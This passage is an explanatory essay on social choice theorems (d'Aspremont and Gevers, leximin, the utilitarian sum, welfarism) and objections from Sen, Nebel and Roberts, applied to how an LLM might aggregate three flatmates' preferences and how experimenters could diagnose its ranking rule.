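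- *Continuity*: if one option ranks above another, it still does after small enough changes in utility.
- *Separability*: people who are equally well off under both options don't affect how the two rank, however well or badly off they are.
- *Minimal equity*: in at least one case where a change would help a worse-off person, harm a better-off one and leave their positions in the same order, the rule doesn't reject the change.

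| Class | People | Conditions | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal unit comparability | 2 or more | anonymity, strong Pareto | utilitarian sum |
| Ordinal level comparability | 2 or more | anonymity, weak Pareto, continuity | the utility of whoever is in one fixed position, such as the worst off |
| Ordinal level comparability | 3 or more | anonymity, strong Pareto, separability, minimal equity | leximin |
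| Cardinal full comparability | 3 or more | anonymity, strong Pareto, separability, minimal equity | leximin, or a rule that always prefers a higher total |
| Cardinal full comparability | 3 or more | anonymity, strong Pareto, separability, continuity | utilitarian sum |

Every row also assumes universal domain, a complete and transitive ranking, at least three options, independence, and a tie between two options whenever each person is equally well off under both. d'Aspremont and Gevers proved the result for unit comparability and the result that singles out leximin. Blackorby and Bossert present the other results, which draw on work by Gevers and Roberts on positions, by Deschamps and Gevers on full comparability, and by Maskin on the sum.

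Together, independence and the condition about ties imply *welfarism*, which means that the ranking depends only on the utilities. If a concert and a party would give each flatmate the same utility, the rule can't rank the concert higher for being more cultured. Roberts argued in 1980 that weak Pareto gives nearly the same result, with other features of the options mattering only in ties. Hammond's *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem* (1996) presents a two-person counterexample and repairs the theorem with a different continuity condition. A rule meets that condition if adding the same amount to everyone's utility never changes its ranking, which is true in all three classes here.

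### Why comparing only gains leads to the sum

Suppose only Ana and Cal are choosing between a concert and a film. Ana's utilities are 7 for the concert and 5 for the film, and Cal's are 1 and 3, so each option totals 8.

Under cardinal unit comparability, we can subtract a different constant from each person's utilities. If we subtract 5 from Ana's and 1 from Cal's, the concert gives Ana 2 and Cal 0, and the film gives Ana 0 and Cal 2. The options now differ only in which person gets 2.

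Suppose the rule ranked the concert higher. By anonymity, it would still do so if Ana and Cal swapped utilities. But the film would then give Ana 2 and Cal 0, which is what the concert gave them before, so by welfarism the film should rank higher. Ranking the film higher at the start leads to the same contradiction, so the two must tie. If Ana's utility for the concert then rises, the concert has the higher total and wins by strong Pareto.

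With more people, we repeatedly put each option's utilities in order, then subtract the smaller number in each matching pair from both numbers. d'Aspremont and Gevers adapted this proof from Milnor's work on decisions under uncertainty. To apply the proof to the flatmates, we first lower Cal's utility for the dinner from 3 to 2, so that the party and the dinner both total 13.

| Step | Party | Dinner |
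|---|---|---|
| Start (Ana, Ben, Cal) | 7, 6, 0 | 6, 5, 2 |
| Put in order | 0, 6, 7 | 2, 5, 6 |
| Subtract | 0, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Put in order | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 2 |
| Subtract | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Put in order | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The two options end up identical, so they tie. Restoring Cal's third point makes the dinner better for him and no worse for anyone else, so the dinner ranks higher.

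If an LLM aggregator responds to the sizes of gains, ignores levels and meets the other conditions, it must rank the dinner first, the party second and the quiet night last. It can't give Cal's gains extra weight just because he is badly off. It could still read his words as describing a larger gain, since the theorem doesn't cover how a model reads words.

If a model of this kind disagrees with the sum, it must be breaking one of the other conditions. For example, it might break anonymity by favouring the account holder. If Ana has the account and each of her points counts three times, the party beats the dinner by 27 to 26. Dropping anonymity leaves weighted sums, in which each person's weight stays the same for every decision.

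Independence may also fail. Wojtowicz and colleagues' rule for protecting whoever benefits least measures each person's gain over a random choice of option, which would give Ana an average utility of 5.67, Ben 5 and Cal 2.33. The smallest gains are −2.33 for the party, 0 for the dinner and −1.67 for the quiet night. The rule picks the dinner, as the sum does, but ranks the quiet night above the party. If the quiet night became perfect for Ana and unbearable for Cal, the smallest gains would be −1 for the party and −1.67 for the dinner. The party would then rank above the dinner, although nobody had changed their mind about either.

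### Why comparing only levels leads to positions

From lowest to highest, the flatmates' utilities are 0, 6 and 7 for the party, 3, 5 and 6 for the dinner, and 4, 4 and 4 for the quiet night. Under ordinal level comparability, an anonymous and continuous rule that satisfies weak Pareto must compare the options by the utility at one position in this order and ignore the rest. Using the lowest position is maximin, which selects the quiet night. Using the middle position, the median that majority judgment starts from, selects the party, as does using the highest.

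A rule of this kind violates strong Pareto because it doesn't respond when someone outside the chosen position becomes slightly better off. Therefore, no anonymous rule in this class can satisfy both continuity and strong Pareto.

Leximin gives up continuity. To see why the class leads to leximin, suppose Ben is indifferent between two options, and switching from one to the other would raise Cal from 0 to 1 and lower Ana from 10 to 5. Stretching everyone's scale in the same way can turn 0, 1, 5 and 10 into 0, 4, 9 and 10, so that Cal gains 4 and Ana loses 1. The rule must treat the two cases alike, so the sizes of the changes can't matter. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that, in conflicts like this, the rule must either always favor the worse-off person or always favor the better-off person. Minimal equity rules out the second.

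Leximin is a demanding rule. Suppose the dinner would be worth 10 each to Ana and Ben and 3 to Cal, while the quiet night is still worth 4 each to Ana and Ben and 3.1 to Cal. Leximin picks the quiet night, even though Cal gains only 0.1 and Ana and Ben each lose 6. A model that appeared to follow leximin on the original profile but chose the dinner here would be weighing gains as well as levels.

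### When the model responds to both

In 1977, d'Aspremont and Gevers doubted that someone who could compare gains between people would have a natural reason not to compare levels too. Full comparability allows both comparisons, but with three or more people, the conditions in the table still leave only leximin and rules that follow the total. A rule that follows the total may break ties between outcomes with equal totals, unless it is also continuous.

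The restriction to three or more people matters for interpreting Du's experiments, which had two users. A rule that counts the lower rating twice and the higher one once satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity and minimal equity. It also satisfies separability, which follows from strong Pareto when there are only two people. So if Claude followed this rule with two users, its mixed record would be consistent with all the conditions. With three users, a rule of this kind must violate at least one of them.

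It breaks only separability, as the case of Dee, the flatmate who is away on Friday, shows. Suppose the worst-off person's utility counts five times, the next person's twice and the other two people's once each. If Dee is having a wonderful trip and her utility is 10, the quiet night beats the dinner by 42 to 41. If she has lost her luggage and her utility is −1, the dinner beats the quiet night by 12 to 11. Dee has no stake in the decision, but her utility changes the result because, when she is worst off, the largest weight goes to her instead of Cal.

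Full comparability allows many more rules if separability is not required. In their 2002 survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers describe a family of rules that score an option by the lowest of several weighted averages of people's utilities. The family includes the sum and maximin, and they call the result an "embarrassment of riches".

A model could instead keep separability but give different results after a change that full comparability permits. For example, it could measure each person's distance from "fine", which is set at 4, double the distances below that level, halve those above it, and add them up.

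| | Party | Dinner | Quiet night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | −5.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 added to everyone's utilities | 6.5 | 7 | 6 |

The quiet night wins at first, but the dinner wins when everyone's scores are 4 points higher. The rule satisfies all five conditions above. But on the standard account, it uses more information than full comparability allows, because it needs a fixed zero at "fine".

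A model may also follow no single rule. Suppose Cal writes either that a party would be unbearable or that he would give it 0 out of 10. When asked about Cal alone, the model gives all three options the same scores in both cases. But when it reads all three flatmates' messages, it recommends the quiet night if Cal wrote "unbearable" and the dinner if he wrote "0 out of 10". No social welfare functional can produce both recommendations, because the utility profile is the same. Either the wording affects how the model combines utilities, or the model uses different scores for the group than the ones it gave separately.

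### Whether the unit or the welfare has changed

Sen objects that the invariance conditions in these theorems don't distinguish a doubling of everyone's welfare from a halving of the unit used to measure it. The theorems therefore may not show that someone who can compare gains but not levels ought to be a utilitarian.

Nebel avoids the ambiguity by stating rules in terms of well-being itself, without numbers, so there is no unit to change. Invariance becomes a claim about real changes, for example that doubling everyone's well-being under every option never affects which option is better. This may be true, but it needs a moral argument, and pointing out that scales are arbitrary isn't one.

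He applies this to rules with a special level, like the one that treats people below "fine" differently. He thinks such a rule requires no richer measurement, because the special level is part of the moral principle, not of the structure of well-being. Similarly, a collector who accepts only minerals above a certain hardness doesn't need to know how much harder one mineral is than another.

The best reply, which Nebel sets out himself, is that we may be able to tell how well off people are only by comparing them with other people or other options. If everyone's well-being rose by the same amount under every option, none of those comparisons would change, and a rule that changed its ranking would depend on a fact nobody could detect. Nebel answers that the right ranking may sometimes be unknowable, and that we can have reason to think one option better before we know exactly how well off anyone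 is. He grants that rules without special levels are simpler, which counts in their favour.

The reply is stronger as advice for designing an aggregator than as an argument about ethics. A model can't apply a special level unless the messages contain some evidence of who is below that level.

Nebel also questions the use of anonymity in the argument for the sum. Swapping Ana's and Cal's utilities assumes that Ana's 2 and Cal's 2 are the same level, but levels can't be compared between people if only gains are comparable. The argument therefore needs the stronger principle that the ranking depends on the sizes of people's gains and losses, not on who has them. Together with strong Pareto, this principle yields the sum without any invariance condition, and Nebel thinks the principle comes too close to assuming the conclusion.

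A utilitarian could reply that impartiality requires this principle when we can compare only gains. But another rule could give each person a separate baseline and put more weight on whoever is furthest below their own. If each flatmate's baseline is a quiet night and the weights are 3, 2 and 1, the party scores −5, the dinner 1 and the quiet night 0. This ranks the quiet night above the party, which an unweighted sum would not do, and it does so without assuming that Cal is worse off than Ana.

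### How much the approach achieves

Roberts accepts that comparisons offer a way out of Arrow's result but stresses how restrictive the remaining rules are. Even adding up utilities requires more than the order of people's gains and losses. If a model can work out only that Cal would gain more from switching to the dinner than either Ana or Ben would lose, it can't determine whether his gain exceeds their combined losses. Roberts proves that if a rule uses only the order of gains and losses between the two options it is comparing, and meets versions of Arrow's conditions, it must give two people equal weight and ignore everyone else.

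The quiet night makes it possible to compare the flatmates' gains and losses. Ana's loss from switching from the party to the dinner equals Ben's loss from switching from the dinner to the quiet night. Ana and Ben's combined loss from switching from the party to the dinner therefore equals Ben's loss from switching from the party to the quiet night. Cal's gain is larger than that, so the dinner has the higher total. The usual independence condition allows the quiet night to be used this way, because it applies only after someone has worked out the utilities. An app that showed the model only two options at a time would withhold this information.

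Roberts also shows that considerations other than utility can play only a limited role, even without a Pareto condition. Suppose a model takes 2 points off the dinner's total because the dinner would mean using a neighbour's food without asking. The party then wins by 13 to 12. If someone rewrites the scores on a scale of 0 to 100, the same penalty leaves the dinner ahead by 138 to 130. Under full comparability, such a consideration can change how much weight each person gets, or decide the outcome regardless of people's utilities, but it can't count as a fixed amount. If only gains are comparable, it can't change the weights either.

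d'Aspremont and Gevers's 2002 survey suggests a reply. They don't expect the theory to supply a ready-made recipe for every decision, but they think it helps people find out which value judgments are compatible. On this view it is useful to learn that only a few rules remain. Someone who wants a fixed penalty for using the neighbour's food learns that they also need a fixed unit of well-being.

Roberts proposes estimating richer comparisons when they are meaningful but unavailable. Suppose a model assigns a 70 percent chance to Cal gaining 3 from the dinner and a 30 percent chance to his exaggerating and gaining only 1. His expected gain is 2.4, more than the 2 that Ana and Ben would lose, so the dinner has the higher expected total. A more cautious model would leave the two options unranked. Roberts acknowledges that such estimates involve some conjecture. They also don't help if the comparison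 is meaningless.

### Which diagnoses survive

The objections weaken the moral argument more than they weaken a diagnosis of a model's behaviour. Nebel denies that a comparability class gives anyone a reason to accept the matching invariance condition. An experimenter doesn't need such a reason, because rewording tests check whether the model's rankings stay the same. If they do, and the other conditions hold, the model ranks options as the sum or leximin would, whether or not it should. The objections also don't undermine evidence that a model violates anonymity, independence or separability.

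If Nebel is right, a change in a model's ranking when everyone becomes equally better off does not show that the model uses richer information than its class allows. The model may need only comparisons of levels and gains, together with a principle that singles out one level.

Roberts's remedy makes it harder to conclude that a model follows no single rule. If Cal's calmer wording lowers the model's estimate of the probability of a large loss, his preferences will seem to count for less, even though the model maximises the expected total every time. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to show that the model's estimates of everyone's utilities stayed the same while its recommendation changed.
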